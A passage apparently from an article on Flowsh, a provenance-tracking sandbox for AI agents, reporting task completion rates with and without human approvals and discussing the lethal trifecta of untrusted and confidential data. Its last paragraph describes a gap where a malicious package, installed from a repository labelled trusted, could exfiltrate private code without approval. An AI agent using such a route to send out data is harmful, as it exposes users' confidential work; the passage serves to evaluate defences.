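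Flowsh completed 58.8% of the ordinary runs without approvals, compared with 94.1% in the permissive sandbox. All the failures were in tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data.

| Data the task needed | Runs completed without approvals | Runs completed with approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted and confidential | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
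| Untrusted and confidential | 6 of 27 | 21 of 27 |

The runs in the last row meet the first two conditions of the lethal trifecta, and they make up more than half of all runs. Their tasks are ordinary office work, such as comparing a confidential project with papers from the web. Approvals allowed most of these tasks to be completed, with an average of 1.2 requests per completed task across the whole set. The permissive sandbox would have needed 6.7 to be equally safe. But the test assumed an approver who never makes mistakes, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people decide better when they can see where the data came from. Completed tasks also took 17% to 34% longer than in the permissive sandbox.

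Flowsh would not necessarily stop the malicious packages that Willison raised as an objection to auto mode. The researchers' sample settings label package repositories as trusted, and their policy lets a command that has read only trusted data send private information to any server. If Ben's agent installs a malicious package before it has read anything untrusted, the package could upload his private code without his approval. Developers can remove that permission, but Kim and colleagues expect that the agent would then need approval more often and complete fewer tasks without it.
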